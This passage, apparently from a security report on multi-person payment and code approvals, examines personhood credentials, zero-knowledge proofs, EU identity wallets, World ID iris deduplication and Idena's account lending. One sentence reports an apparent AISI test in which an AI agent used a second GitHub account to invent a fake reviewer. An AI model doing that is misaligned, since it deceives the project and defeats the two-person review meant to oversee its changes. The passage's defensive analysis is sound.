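Difficult pairs require photographs of real people who look alike, and data-protection law restricts the use of those photographs too. Paid volunteers are the obvious source, but a small deployer would struggle to find enough of them, so the provider is better placed to supply a tested set. The software must also withdraw a planted match as soon as both reviewers confirm it, so that no guard goes looking for the volunteer.

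## Personhood credentials issued by trusted institutions

A personhood credential is a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Two such credentials might show that two people approved a payment even if nobody learned their names. By contrast, the AI Act requires a log that names two reviewers, but the names are weak evidence that two people did the work.

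In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed that trusted institutions such as governments issue these credentials. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential and could not trace how the person used it, even by pooling records with the websites they visited. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, mainly wanted to stop one operator from running large numbers of fake accounts. Their proposal relied on their view that AI could not pass as a person offline or forge strong cryptography.

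Approvals are a harder test of the idea, because a rule of two fails as soon as one person has two credentials.

### From enrolment to expiry

If the finance director wants a credential from a government office, she shows her passport, and the office checks that nobody has already used that passport number to get one. An issuer could instead compare irises or fingerprints, or let existing members vouch for new ones. Adler and colleagues point out that vouching is better evidence that someone exists than that she has no second credential, since one person can belong to several separate social circles. All of these checks can fail in familiar ways. For example, an impostor with a forged licence good enough to get him a job might also be able to use it to get a personhood credential.

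Her phone then creates a pair of keys, much as a hardware login key does. The phone keeps the private key, and the office adds the public key to its list of valid ones. The office has to remember that it has issued a credential for her passport number, but it need not record which public key is hers. It should also avoid recording when it added each key, because the time could link her key to her passport number.

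The credential expires after a fixed period, or the issuing office periodically checks that the holder still has the passport used to obtain it. Either rule limits how long a thief or borrower can use the credential.

If an approver loses the phone that holds her credential, and the issuer doesn't know which key is hers, it can't cancel the credential. If it issues a new one anyway, she has two until the old one expires, so anyone who wants a second vote can claim to have lost a phone. Adler and colleagues suggest back-up codes and hardware tokens for recovery, and say that an issuer should encrypt any identifying information it keeps for that purpose. They also suggest short lifetimes, so that somebody who loses a credential can wait for the next one. If credentials last 30 days, the average wait is 15 days, which would be a serious problem for a company with only two approvers.

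### Proving something without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball, which look the same to him, and a woman wants to convince him that their colours differ. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and holds them out again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 right answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

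The finance director's phone does something similar with numbers. It proves that it holds a private key matching one of the public keys on the office's list, without showing which one. In modern versions, the phone can send the whole proof in one message.

Such a proof would show that a credential holder approved the payment, but two proofs would not show that two people did, because the proofs reveal nothing about the keys used to make them. Two proofs from the treasurer would look the same as one from him and one from the finance director.

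### A code for each approval

To count people, the system also needs a context pseudonym, a code that is always the same for one person in one setting and that nobody can link to her codes elsewhere. Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, describe two main ways to compute such codes for the European Union's planned identity wallets. In both, the phone combines a secret number, which never changes, with the name of the setting. The calculation is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse:

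code = F(secret, setting)

One version of F is a keyed hash, a standard scrambling function. The other turns the setting's name into a number and raises it to the power of the secret, using arithmetic that keeps only remainders. With small numbers, this version is simple enough to check on a calculator.

Suppose the system keeps only remainders after division by 23, and it converts the names of two payment requests, A and B, into the numbers 5 and 7. The treasurer's secret is 6 and the finance director's is 15. For request A, the treasurer's phone computes 5⁶ = 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8.

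| Request | Treasurer's code (secret 6) | Finance director's code (secret 15) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (number 5) | 8 | 19 |
| B (number 7) | 4 | 14 |

When both of them approve request A, the system receives 8 and 19. The codes differ, so they come from two credentials, and the system has not learned a name. If the treasurer approves again, his phone produces another 8 and the system rejects the duplicate. On request B his code is 4, and nobody without his secret can connect it with the 8. (With numbers this small, anyone could try all the possible secrets in a few minutes. Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits or more.)

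Each approval also includes a zero-knowledge proof, which prevents the treasurer from inventing a code. The proof shows that he holds a valid credential, that the credential contains his secret in sealed form, and that his phone computed the code from that secret and this setting.

Nobody else should know the secret, including the issuer. A code made from a passport number would give very little privacy, because anyone with a list of passport numbers could compute every holder's code and look for a match. In the design by Mayrhofer and colleagues, the issuer signs the sealed secret without seeing it, and must ensure that nobody gets two different secrets signed. If the finance director moves her secret to a new phone, her codes stay the same, so a replacement credential gives her no second vote. But if the secret leaks, anyone who has it could link all her past approvals. In the version based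 on powers and remainders, a future quantum computer could link them even without a leak.

The choice of setting determines whether an approver's decisions can be linked. If each request is its own setting, they can't be, which stops anyone from profiling an approver but also from noticing that the same approver passed every fraudulent payment. If the setting is the whole payment system, the finance director has one code for all her approvals, and the company can count her refusals or withdraw her right to approve. This broader setting seems better for most companies. Whoever makes a request must not be able to change its setting. Otherwise the treasurer could rename request A as request B between two approvals, supply the codes 8 and 4, and pass as two people if the system counted both towards the same payment.

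### Adding evidence from other people

A credential from an authority shows that a person exists, but not whether anyone has reason to trust them. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) adds a second kind of credential, which people issue to each other to record that they have met or worked together. It defines the security requirements for combining the two, such as resistance to Sybil attacks, and gives efficient ways to meet them. Garg and Montgomery, who were both involved in that work, give the example in *Zero Knowledge Proofs for the Decentralized Trust Graph* of a cryptographer who wants to prove that other cryptographers have endorsed her without revealing which ones.

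The Linux kernel may become an early test of personhood credentials. Each kernel developer must currently get two others to sign their cryptographic key. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* explains that this only works if the record of who signed for whom is public, and that one man maintains the keys by hand. A proposed replacement, Linux ID, would let developers get a personhood credential from a recognised issuer and then collect signed endorsements from maintainers, according to Affinidi, which is helping to build it. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026) cites the XZ Utils backdoor and North Korean developers as reasons for the change.

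Douceur found that when new members are admitted by vouching, false members can keep vouching for more of their own. Requiring every new member to have a personhood credential as well fixes this weakness, because each false member then uses up somebody's credential.

A credential based on endorsements would have done less against Jia Tan at XZ Utils, who needed only one identity and could probably have got an endorsement from Lasse Collin. If the endorsers are hidden, a project can check that three people vouched for a newcomer, but it may not see that all three work for the same company or vouch only for each other.

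### What European wallets supply

The European Union is building something close to the necessary infrastructure. By 24 December 2026, every member state must offer its residents a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official identity data. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official who says practically no country will meet that deadline. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 states would be late.

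*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using these wallets to let websites admit only visitors who have a person behind them. A user's wallet shows her identity data to one issuer, which gives her a limited number of tokens for a fixed period. The issuer signs each token without seeing its contents (a blind signature), so it can't recognise the token later. Her browser then uses up a token at each site she visits. The site learns only that an issuer it trusts signed the token.

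This design protects privacy too well for approvals, because a site can't tell whether two tokens came from the same person. Porcelli expects issuers to set the quota well above what ordinary reading needs, so the treasurer could use two tokens to approve the same payment and count as two approvers. An ideal version of the proposal would replace the tokens with one context pseudonym per person at each site. An approval system needs this, but wallets don't support such pseudonyms yet.

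Porcelli goes through the existing laws, standards and software to see what is missing:

| What an anonymous approval system needs | What European wallets offer in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| One official identity per person | The law requires this within each member state |
| Proof of holding that identity without giving a name | Specifications exist, but the official reference app does not turn the feature on |
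| A different pseudonym for each service | The law requires this |
| No second pseudonym for the same person at one service | Planners want it, but the current design does not support it |
| Use by any company or project | An organisation must register before it can ask a wallet for data |

The most serious gap is that nothing limits how many pseudonyms a user can have. She can delete her pseudonym at a service and create another, and she may have several wallets, each with its own pseudonym. If a payment system counted each pseudonym as a person, the treasurer could approve a payment, delete his pseudonym, and approve the payment again under a new one.

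A company that doesn't mind knowing its approvers' names can avoid the problem by asking each approver's wallet for official identity data and checking that no two sets describe the same person. That would be considerably better than photographing a driving licence, and it doesn't need any of the features that are still missing.

### Three issuers and one person

The Linux ID proposal would accept credentials from an employer, a government authority or the Linux Foundation. Suppose a project accepts one issuer of each kind and requires three approvals for a release. A developer with a credential from each has three different secrets, and so three different codes. If the issuers don't compare their lists, he can approve the release three times, and every proof will be valid.

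Adler and colleagues recognise that one person can use credentials from three issuers to open three accounts. They accept this because they prefer several issuers to one, and because a person with three accounts can do much less harm than a person with a hundred. That is reasonable for a social network, but it doesn't help with a rule that requires three approvers, since an attacker with three accounts could give all three approvals.

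If a service accepts m issuers and requires k approvals, those approvals could come from as few as k/m people, rounded up. To be sure of t different people, it needs m(t − 1) + 1 approvals. With three issuers, a service that wants three people would need seven approvals, because two people could supply six.

A simpler solution is to require that all approvals of a request use credentials from the same issuer. Three approvals made with different credentials from one government then come from three people, provided that the government gives each person only one credential. However, a maintainer with a government credential and a colleague with an employer's credential could not approve the same request, so each group of approvers has to agree on an issuer in advance.

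Adler and colleagues suggest two other remedies. In the first, a service would accept only issuers whose rules make it hard to qualify for more than one, such as two states that each require residence. This works fairly well for most people, but someone with homes in both states might still get two credentials. The European wallets have a similar problem, because the law requires identity data to be unique only within each country.

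Alternatively, issuers that rely on the same identity card could check with each other whether somebody has already used it, possibly without exchanging their lists. *xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) describes a system that helps aid organisations find people registered with more than one of them. It finds records that nearly match while protecting the recipients' data, and is about a hundred times faster than existing systems. But some people will have chosen one issuer because they didn't want any contact with another, and a comparison between the two would take that choice away.

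None of these remedies protects against a dishonest issuer. An official who controls the enrolment system could create three credentials for himself, and the zero-knowledge proofs would make them indistinguishable from legitimate ones. The issuer therefore belongs on the list of parties whose compromise would give an attacker enough approvals. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits, but two or three extra credentials would probably be harder for an audit to detect than large-scale fraud.

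### Authority and blame

Before releasing $2 million, a company needs to know that both approvers have the authority to approve the payment, as well as that they are two real people. Adler and colleagues say that holders can combine a personhood credential with others that prove more about them, and the framework of Choudhuri and colleagues allows for attributes such as affiliation with an institution. The company could issue a credential that says its holder may approve large payments, and each approver's phone would prove that she has both credentials. The proof must also show that both belong to the same person. Otherwise the treasurer could combine the finance director's authority credential with a friend's personhood credential to supply the second approval.

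Such approvers would not be very anonymous. If five people can approve large payments, two codes could belong to only ten possible pairs of people. Anyone who knows that two of the five are on holiday can narrow this to three pairs.

The personhood credential may mainly help a company find duplicates on its staff list, which it still needs in order to know whom it has authorised. Suppose a company asks every new employee for the code their credential generates for the setting "employees of this company". A fraudster who takes two jobs there under two stolen names would produce the same code twice, if the company accepts only one issuer and he uses his own credential both times. The company could detect this without storing anyone's face or fingerprints. But he could evade the check by borrowing or renting somebody else's credential for the second job.

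Anonymous approvers are harder to hold to account. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential alone doesn't identify anyone whom a victim could sue. Their main sanction is suspension, in which a service blocks a code and the holder can't come back with a new one. Suspension may be enough for a forum, but someone who has stolen $2 million won't mind losing access to the payment system. The law often requires banks to know their customers' names, and Mayrhofer and colleagues exclude such cases from their design.

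There are still good reasons to hide an approver's name from some people. A maintainer who refuses a change may face personal attacks, and an insider looking for an accomplice can't easily bribe or threaten an approver he can't identify. One compromise is to give each approver a permanent code and have an outside auditor keep the matching names sealed. Colleagues would see only that approver 19 had refused a payment, and the auditor could unseal the names after a theft. Approvers have to trust the auditor, and those who expect the names to stay sealed may become careless.

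Like any enrolment check, the credential also provides little evidence of who, or what, uses it later. Adler and colleagues concede that a holder might hand a verified account to an AI agent, and Porcelli's design deliberately allows a person's software to spend her tokens. She may therefore never have seen a request approved with her credential. A company could ask her to unlock the phone for every approval, which would at least make it inconvenient to delegate the whole job to a program.

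### Exclusion, state power and pressure

Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. Refugees may find it particularly hard to get or keep a credential. Porcelli's design also excludes people from outside the EU and anyone without a suitable phone. These limits may affect few employees within a company, but they might prevent some of an open-source project's best maintainers from approving anything.

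A project can include these people by accepting more issuers, but everyone else could then get additional credentials too, which makes it harder to count distinct approvers. Requiring all approvers to use credentials from the same issuer helps, as long as each issuer covers enough of the project's members to form a quorum.

Governments gain power over people who depend on their credentials. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. Under Porcelli's design, a state can stop someone from getting new tokens by revoking her identity data, though she can still use the tokens she already has. The state would keep this power even in the ideal version of the design.

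A state can also issue genuine credentials for people who don't exist. LF Decentralized Trust thinks a state was most likely behind the XZ attack. If so, that state could have given its agents credentials for as many invented contributors as it needed. To make such attacks harder, a project could require approvals from holders of credentials issued by two governments that are unlikely to cooperate. This would reduce its members' privacy, because each approval would reveal which country issued the credential. The project would also need some assurance that the same person didn't hold credentials from both governments.

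Some critics would rather not base personhood credentials on official identity. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that digital identity schemes are vulnerable to exclusion, theft and coercion, and that people should have rights online that don't depend on their identity. It examines one alternative, the pseudonym party, where people gather in person to get an anonymous credential. If all the gatherings happen at the same time, nobody can attend two. This applies Douceur's idea of simultaneous tests to people instead of computers. Pseudonym parties need no documents, but everyone has to attend, which would be difficult for maintainers on several continents.

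Widespread use of credentials might also put pressure on people who don't want one. Adler and colleagues worry that readers will dismiss what unverified people write, and that credential holders may feel they have to reveal more about themselves to seem trustworthy. Anonymous proofs could add to the pressure, because few websites would ask every visitor for a passport, but many might ask for a proof that reveals nothing. Adler and colleagues leave open whether laws that stop a service from demanding government identification should also stop it from demanding a credential based on that identification.

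Under EU law, services may not refuse a pseudonym unless the law requires identification, according to *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (III)*, published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD). This rule does not settle whether a service may turn away somebody who has no EU digital identity wallet.

The pressure to present a credential is much easier to limit in an approval system than on the open web. A software project could ask for credentials only from the dozen or so people who can approve a release, and let everyone else report bugs and send in changes without them.

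## World ID: one credential per iris

World issues personhood credentials to people who let it photograph their irises. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the project, and Tools for Humanity develops most of its technology. World tries to give each person only one credential worldwide by comparing every newcomer's irises with those of everyone already enrolled. European law, by contrast, makes an official identity unique only within each member state, so somebody with ties to two countries might hold two.

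In April 2026 World said it had enrolled nearly 18 million people in 160 countries. Proof of Talk, a conference organiser that reviewed several similar systems, points out that nobody has audited the figure. World had claimed 10 million in January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*.

A World ID does not always require an iris scan. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that users can take a selfie, submit a government identity document or visit an Orb, the company's iris camera, and that each business decides which of these it requires. The search for duplicate irises covers only people who visited an Orb. If an approval rule also accepted selfies, there would be much weaker evidence that the approvers were different people.

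### From the Orb to the phone

If the finance director wants the strongest kind of World ID, enrolment works roughly like this:

1. The Orb, a device about the size of a football, photographs her irises and checks that a living person is in front of it.
2. Software turns an iris image into an iris code, a string of 12,800 ones and zeros that describes the pattern. It also makes a mask, which marks the parts of the code that are unusable because, for example, an eyelid was in the way.
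3. The Orb encrypts the images, sends them to her phone and deletes its own copy.
4. Several outside organisations each receive a fragment of the code. Together they compare it with the fragments of all earlier codes.
5. If they find no match, they store the new fragments and she gets her credential.

The description of the deletion in step 3 comes from World itself, as quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. The company also says it never has access to the images.

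When she uses the credential later, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that she is one of the people enrolled. The proof is not tied to her iris code, according to WorldDAO's copy of an older World white paper. That protects her privacy, but it also means an ordinary proof shows only that somebody could unlock her phone, as with any other credential. World's version of the context pseudonym is called a nullifier. According to World's April 2026 announcement, nullifiers in the latest version are one-time-use, to strengthen anonymity. An approval system would have to make sure that the treasurer still produced the same nullifier if he tried to approve one payment twice.

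### Comparing codes that nobody holds

Two scans of the same eye are never identical, so the comparison has to measure how far apart two codes are:

distance = (bits that differ) / (bits visible in both scans)

The distance between codes from two different eyes is close to 0.5, because unrelated bits agree about half the time. Two scans of the same eye give a much lower distance, and the software declares a match when the distance is below a set limit. A tilted head shifts the whole code, so the software also tries 31 slightly rotated versions.

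If World kept all the codes in one database, anyone who stole it would have data about millions of people's eyes, which those people can never change. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to use secure multi-party computation to split the work among three parties, none of which sees a complete code.

The distance calculation treats each visible 1 as +1, each visible 0 as −1 and each hidden bit as 0. It multiplies the two codes bit by bit and adds up the results, so each agreement adds one and each disagreement subtracts one. If 10,000 bits are visible in both scans and the total is 4,000, then 7,000 bits agree and 3,000 differ, so the distance is 0.3.

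The parties therefore need a way to multiply numbers that none of them knows. A standard one is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a number as the starting height of a random line. To share the number 3, choose a line such as 3 + 2x, and give the three parties its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3. One height alone does not determine where the line starts, but any two do. Do the same for the number 4 with the line 4 + x. Each party then multiplies the two numbers it has:

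| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Share of 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Product | 25 | 42 | 63 |

The three products lie on a curve, and its starting height is 3 × 25 − 3 × 42 + 63 = 12, which is 3 × 4. The parties have multiplied the two secrets without any of them seeing either. (Real systems keep only remainders, so that a single share reveals nothing at all, and take further steps so that the parties do not learn the total either.)

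In 2025 World changed the system so that it outputs only whether there was a match, according to Biometric Update, which also reports that neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs any of the computers involved. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) lists the outside parties as the company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley. It reports a speed of up to 50 million comparisons a second. On the model in *Large-Scale MPC*, a full check takes 62 passes through the database. At that top speed, searching 18 million people would take about 22 seconds if each pass counts as a separate comparison for each person, and less than half a second if all 62 count as one.

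The codes stay private only if the parties don't pool their shares, since in the three-party example any two of them could reconstruct everything. Guaranteeing a correct answer requires a stronger assumption. *BioBind* (2026), a design for tying duplicate searches to credentials, points out that the published protocol assumes even a corrupted party follows the rules and only tries to learn more than it should. If a party instead sent wrong numbers, the protocol would not guarantee a correct answer, even if the other two were honest. That assumption is tolerable for protecting people's data from curious staff, but it is a real weakness if somebody wants to get a second credential.

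### More people, more false matches

Every newcomer has to look different from everyone already enrolled. If N people have enrolled, and f is the chance that two different people falsely match, the expected number of false matches for a newcomer is

N × f

With World's own figure of 18 million people and an assumed false-match rate of one in a billion, the chance of falsely matching an honest newcomer is about 0.018, so about one in 56 would be turned away as a duplicate. The assumed rate illustrates the scale of the problem and is not a measurement of World's system.

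| False-match rate | 18 million enrolled | 1 billion enrolled | 8 billion enrolled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a billion | 0.018 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000018 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 1 in 100 trillion | 0.00000018 | 0.00001 | 0.00008 |

A false match rate of one in a billion would be excellent for unlocking a phone, but at that rate World would already have turned away about 162,000 honest people while enrolling 18 million, and it could never enrol most of the world. If one in a billion were the rate for each of the 62 passes, a newcomer could expect up to 1.1 false matches instead of 0.018.

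Daugman (2023), in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, compares this to the birthday problem, in which a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday. At a false-match rate of one in a billion, a group of only about 37,000 people is more likely than not to contain a false match. He concludes that a person's two irises together contain enough detail to tell everybody on Earth apart. That makes World's goal possible in principle, but it doesn't establish how much of that detail an Orb captures on a busy day in a shopping centre.

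### Missed duplicates

For an approval rule, a missed duplicate is worse than a false match, because it gives one person two votes, whereas a false match leaves one honest person without a credential.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose each eye falsely matches a stranger's one time in a million, and fails to match its own earlier scan one time in a hundred. The designer can require both eyes to match before declaring a duplicate, or treat a match in either eye as enough. If the eyes are independent, the results with 18 million people enrolled are:

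| Rule for declaring a duplicate | False matches expected per newcomer | Repeat enrolments missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both eyes must match | 0.000018 | 2% |
| Either eye is enough | 36 | 0.01% |

Under the lenient rule, a person who tried to enrol again would succeed about one time in 50, and could go to another Orb after each failure. The strict rule would turn away almost every newcomer. A lower error rate for each eye would improve both rows, which is why camera quality matters so much. Forrester mentions that eye disorders and alcohol, which can dilate the pupil, may make iris recognition miss genuine matches. In a search for duplicates, a missed match lets the same person enrol again, whereas at a door it locks out the right person.

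Even with perfect iris recognition, one person could get two credentials if both scans were checked against the same copy of the database, because each search would correctly find no match. This could happen if the person used two Orbs within a few seconds of each other, or if an accomplice with access to the system delayed one of the scans. *BioBind* presents preventing this as a requirement for any such system, not as a fault found in World's. The remedy is to search again, just before issuing the credential, for anything added since the first search began.

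The search also cannot detect a fabricated iris code. A random string of 12,800 bits would differ from every enrolled code about as much as a real stranger's code would, so it would pass as new. The Orb is supposed to prevent this by submitting only codes from living people. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research centre at the US National Defense University, warns that states and others might try to compromise Orbs or covertly acquire World IDs. Whoever controls an Orb's keys may be able to create extra World IDs, much like the official who can issue himself three government credentials.

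Independent testing covers part of this. Least Authority's *World* (2024) describes the security firm's two audits of the split comparison protocol, which finished in April and November 2024. World has since replaced that protocol with a newer version, and a comparison protocol can work correctly even when the codes come from a compromised camera. NIST's public test of iris-search software is the natural benchmark for accuracy. It includes a search among 500,000 people, but World's database is 36 times that size, so even an excellent result would need some extrapolation.

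*Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Roberts, 2026) quotes Tiago Sada, the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, as saying that "everything is open source and auditable". Open code is useful, but reading it does not show which code a particular Orb is running.

### The badge on Zoom calls

World's most relevant product for the frauds at Arup and in the New York indictment is a badge for Zoom calls. Zoom and Tools for Humanity announced it in April 2026, and it became generally available in October. Deepfake detectors look for traces of forgery, whereas this check compares the caller with an earlier picture of her. World describes a match between three images:

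- the signed image that the Orb took when she enrolled
- a selfie that she takes on her phone now, with a liveness check
- a frame of the video that the other people on the call can see

If all three match, a "Verified Human" badge appears on her video. This check compares faces, so the accuracy of the iris search is only weak evidence of how accurate the check is. Neither company's announcement gives an error rate for the face comparison.

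Zoom (2026) says the check confirms that a participant "is a human and matches their enrollment". World goes slightly further in its announcement, calling the participant the verified human "who is expected". Roberts goes further still, reporting that the badge shows people are who they claim to be. Zoom's wording is the most accurate, because neither Zoom nor the other participants receive personal data from the check.

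| Claim about the caller | Does the badge support it? |
| --- | --- |
| She is a living human | Yes, if the liveness check works |
| She is the person who enrolled for this World ID | Yes, within the accuracy of the face match |
| She is the finance director | Only if the viewer knows her face, or the company has recorded which World ID is hers |
| The voice is her own | No, because the check ignores audio |

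The third row is more encouraging than it may look, because a fraudster who fakes the chief financial officer's face on screen can't match it to his own Orb image, and if he shows his own face, nobody will take him for the chief financial officer. So the badge can make a familiar face good evidence of identity again. At Arup, the worker recognised the people on the call, and working badges would probably have revealed that they were all fake.

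The badge offers less protection when the employee doesn't know the person's face. In the New York indictment, the supposed lawyer was a stranger to the employee. A conspirator with his own World ID could have appeared undisguised, given a false name and displayed a genuine badge, which might even have made him more convincing.

The host can set up a waiting room that admits only verified people, but in frauds like these the impostor sends the invitation and may well be the host. Anyone on the call can ask another participant to verify, which works even if the host is the impostor, but the employee then has to challenge his chief executive, who may reply that her phone is in another room. As with call-backs, the check is much stronger if the company requires it for any call that leads to a large payment, and if an employee sets up that call himself. He should ask for the check just before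 the decision, because a match when somebody joins is weak evidence of who is on screen an hour later.

### Contracts, banks and agents

Docusign, which handles electronic signatures, is also adding World ID so that signers can show they are human. Biometric Update reports that it will be a premium feature. UC Today's *What If You Weren’t Actually There?* presents the link as a response to AI agents that complete contracts on people's behalf, which leaves it unclear who is accountable. But an anonymous proof that some human signed does not establish who is accountable. A thief who has taken over the finance director's Docusign account could pass with his own World ID unless the software checks that it is the same one she used before.

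On 18 October 2026 World announced a package for banks and financial firms, its first for a particular industry. It combines the World ID app, the Zoom badge and a tool for AI agents. In *World launches World ID suite for banks*, Abrams (2026) lists Bain Capital, VanEck Funds and two other firms as design partners, and notes that World did not name any bank using the product. Roberts describes Bain and VanEck as adopting the technology, and says financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol staff. A company that does this should guard its Orb as carefully as the machine that prints its staff passes.

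World's tool for agents lets a person delegate proofs to an AI agent, which can present them to other services. This may be useful for buying concert tickets, but a delegated proof is much less valuable for approvals, because it shows only that a person once authorised an agent, and a human approver is supposed to look at the request. An approval system should therefore refuse delegated proofs and require a fresh check of the person. World is also working with two software companies on ways to involve the person again. Vercel's customers can already make an automated process wait for human verification and record it. Okta plans a service that checks whether there is a person behind an agent.

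### What the regulators decided

Data-protection authorities have objected to World in many countries. In March 2024, Spain's authority, the AEPD, ordered it to stop collecting data there. Bavaria's authority, the BayLDA, handles the main European case because World's European business is based in Bavaria. According to Proof of Talk, the AEPD reported in December 2024 that the BayLDA had found no proper legal basis for processing biometric data and had ordered World to delete all iris codes stored since the project began. World appealed, saying it wanted the courts to clarify whether its technology meets the EU's legal definition of anonymisation.

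If the split codes count as anonymous, data-protection law mostly stops applying to them. World can argue that no single party holds anything meaningful, and that the only output is a yes or no with no name attached. The objection is that the codes must let the system recognise a returning person, or they would be useless for finding duplicates. This seems fairly strong, although a court could reasonably give weight to how hard it would be for anyone to use the fragments for anything else.

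In February 2026 World told the AEPD that it intended to start again in Spain. The AEPD issued a formal warning on 16 February, and World postponed the relaunch.

Outside Europe, courts and regulators have focused on consent. Proof of Talk reports that in May 2025 Kenya's High Court gave World seven days to delete the iris and face data of more than 300,000 people. The court found that World had not carried out a required privacy risk assessment and had obtained consent by offering cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 Kenyan shillings. In November 2025 Thailand's regulator reportedly ordered World to stop enrolment and delete its existing records, affecting about 1.2 million residents. Payment also matters for approvals, because someone who enrolled only for the money may be willing to sell the account.

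Deleting iris codes conflicts with the promise of one credential per person. If World erases the code of someone in Bangkok, it can no longer recognise her, and she could enrol again at an Orb in another country. To stop her holding two credentials, World would have to cancel the old one when it erases the code, which is difficult if the system was built so that nobody can tell which credential is hers. A user who asks for deletion could cancel her credential from her own phone. An order to delete the codes of a million people, many of whom have stopped using the app, is much harder to carry out without leaving some of them able to hold two credentials.

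Tools for Humanity laid off staff in June 2026 and narrowed its focus to the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Biometric Update. World also has legal problems, so a company that required World ID for approvals would need another way to release payments if a court or a lack of money closed the service in its country.

### Approvals inside a company

A company that already knows its staff would gain fairly little from World ID. Its personnel department has met the treasurer and the finance director and knows they are two people. A hardware key issued in person shows which of them is approving a payment, whereas a World ID does so only if the company records whose it is. Recording that removes most of the anonymity that made the design so complicated.

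The Zoom badge is probably the most useful part, because hardware keys don't help an employee decide whether to believe a face on a screen. But a call-back to a known number protects against the same fraud without requiring anyone to enrol. The badge would be worth having in a firm whose executives routinely give instructions by video to staff who know their faces.

World ID, like a personhood credential from any single issuer, could also catch a false hire who holds jobs under two names. A company could find duplicates among its own staff by comparing their faces, but World's search extends beyond one employer. If two firms asked for a code for the same setting, they could detect a person who worked for both under different names.

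However, employees may not feel free to refuse a scan if their employer puts an Orb in the lobby. Regulators who doubted the consent of people paid in cryptocurrency are unlikely to be less concerned about people who fear for their jobs. If the treasurer and the finance director both approve through World's app, a flaw in the app could also defeat both approvals at once, much as the altered website did at Bybit.

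### Approvals between strangers

An open-source project has more to gain from World ID than an employer does, because it has no personnel department. In AISI's test, the agent needed only a second GitHub account to invent a reviewer. If the project had counted approvals only from people with an Orb credential, the agent would have needed a human to provide the credential.

World ID protects less the more easily an attacker can borrow real people's credentials, and people already trade verified accounts, including World's. Even so, it raises the price of each false reviewer from almost nothing to whatever a willing person charges. That may be enough for a rule that needs two approvals on a minor library, but an attacker prepared to spend more than two years on one project, as at XZ Utils, could pay it.

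For now, low coverage is a bigger obstacle. By its own count, World has enrolled about one person in 450. Developers may be more likely than most people to have enrolled, but a project with a dozen maintainers around the world will probably have some who live far from an Orb, some in countries where regulators have stopped enrolment, and some who refuse on principle. The last group may be large in communities that care about privacy.

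A project could also accept a government wallet from people who don't want an iris scan. But it would then need three approvals to be sure that at least two people had agreed, because one person could hold a credential from each issuer.

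## Idena: real people who lend out their accounts

World tries to ensure that nobody gets a second credential, but it can't stop people from handing over the only one they have. Credential lending means a real person sells, rents or gives away the use of a verified account. Some of the best evidence on it comes from Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 that aimed to give every human one account, one vote and an equal reward, without collecting names or scanning eyes. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examines its first three years. It found that 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts by May 2022, although almost every account had a different person behind it.

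### Six puzzles in two minutes

Every one to three weeks, everyone on Idena took a test at the same time. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles made by other participants. Each puzzle consisted of a few pictures that told a story in one order and made no sense in another.

Because the tests were simultaneous, nobody could finish one and then sit another for a second account. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate from anecdotes that a few unusually quick people managed two accounts at once, and very few managed three. An account got a vote after its holder had passed two tests, and it gained full status after four. It lost that status if the holder kept missing or failing tests.

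Idena also made it risky to buy an account. The network locked up a fifth of what an account earned, and withdrawing that money closed the account. Anyone with the private key could do this, so a seller could take the buyer's payment, withdraw the locked money and leave the buyer with nothing. According to the study, this discouraged sales.

The pseudonym parties mentioned earlier are an in-person version of the same idea. Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, proposed that local groups hold these parties on the same day once a year. Each attendee would get a certificate and a hand stamp that took a few days to wear off, so nobody could collect two certificates. The certificate would be a login name and password that let its holder open one account at each participating service. Ford and Strauss hoped to keep the cost per person close to that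 of an election, which was then $1 to $3 per voter in developed countries.

A party tests uniqueness better than a puzzle because nobody, however quick, can be in two towns at once. But a password on a piece of paper is very easy to give away. Ford and Strauss left open whether organisers could, or should, stop a rich person from paying people to attend and collecting their certificates. Such a buyer would need each person for only one afternoon a year. An Idena account was useless to a buyer unless somebody took the test again every few weeks, so operators hired people to take it.

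### Accounts that moved together

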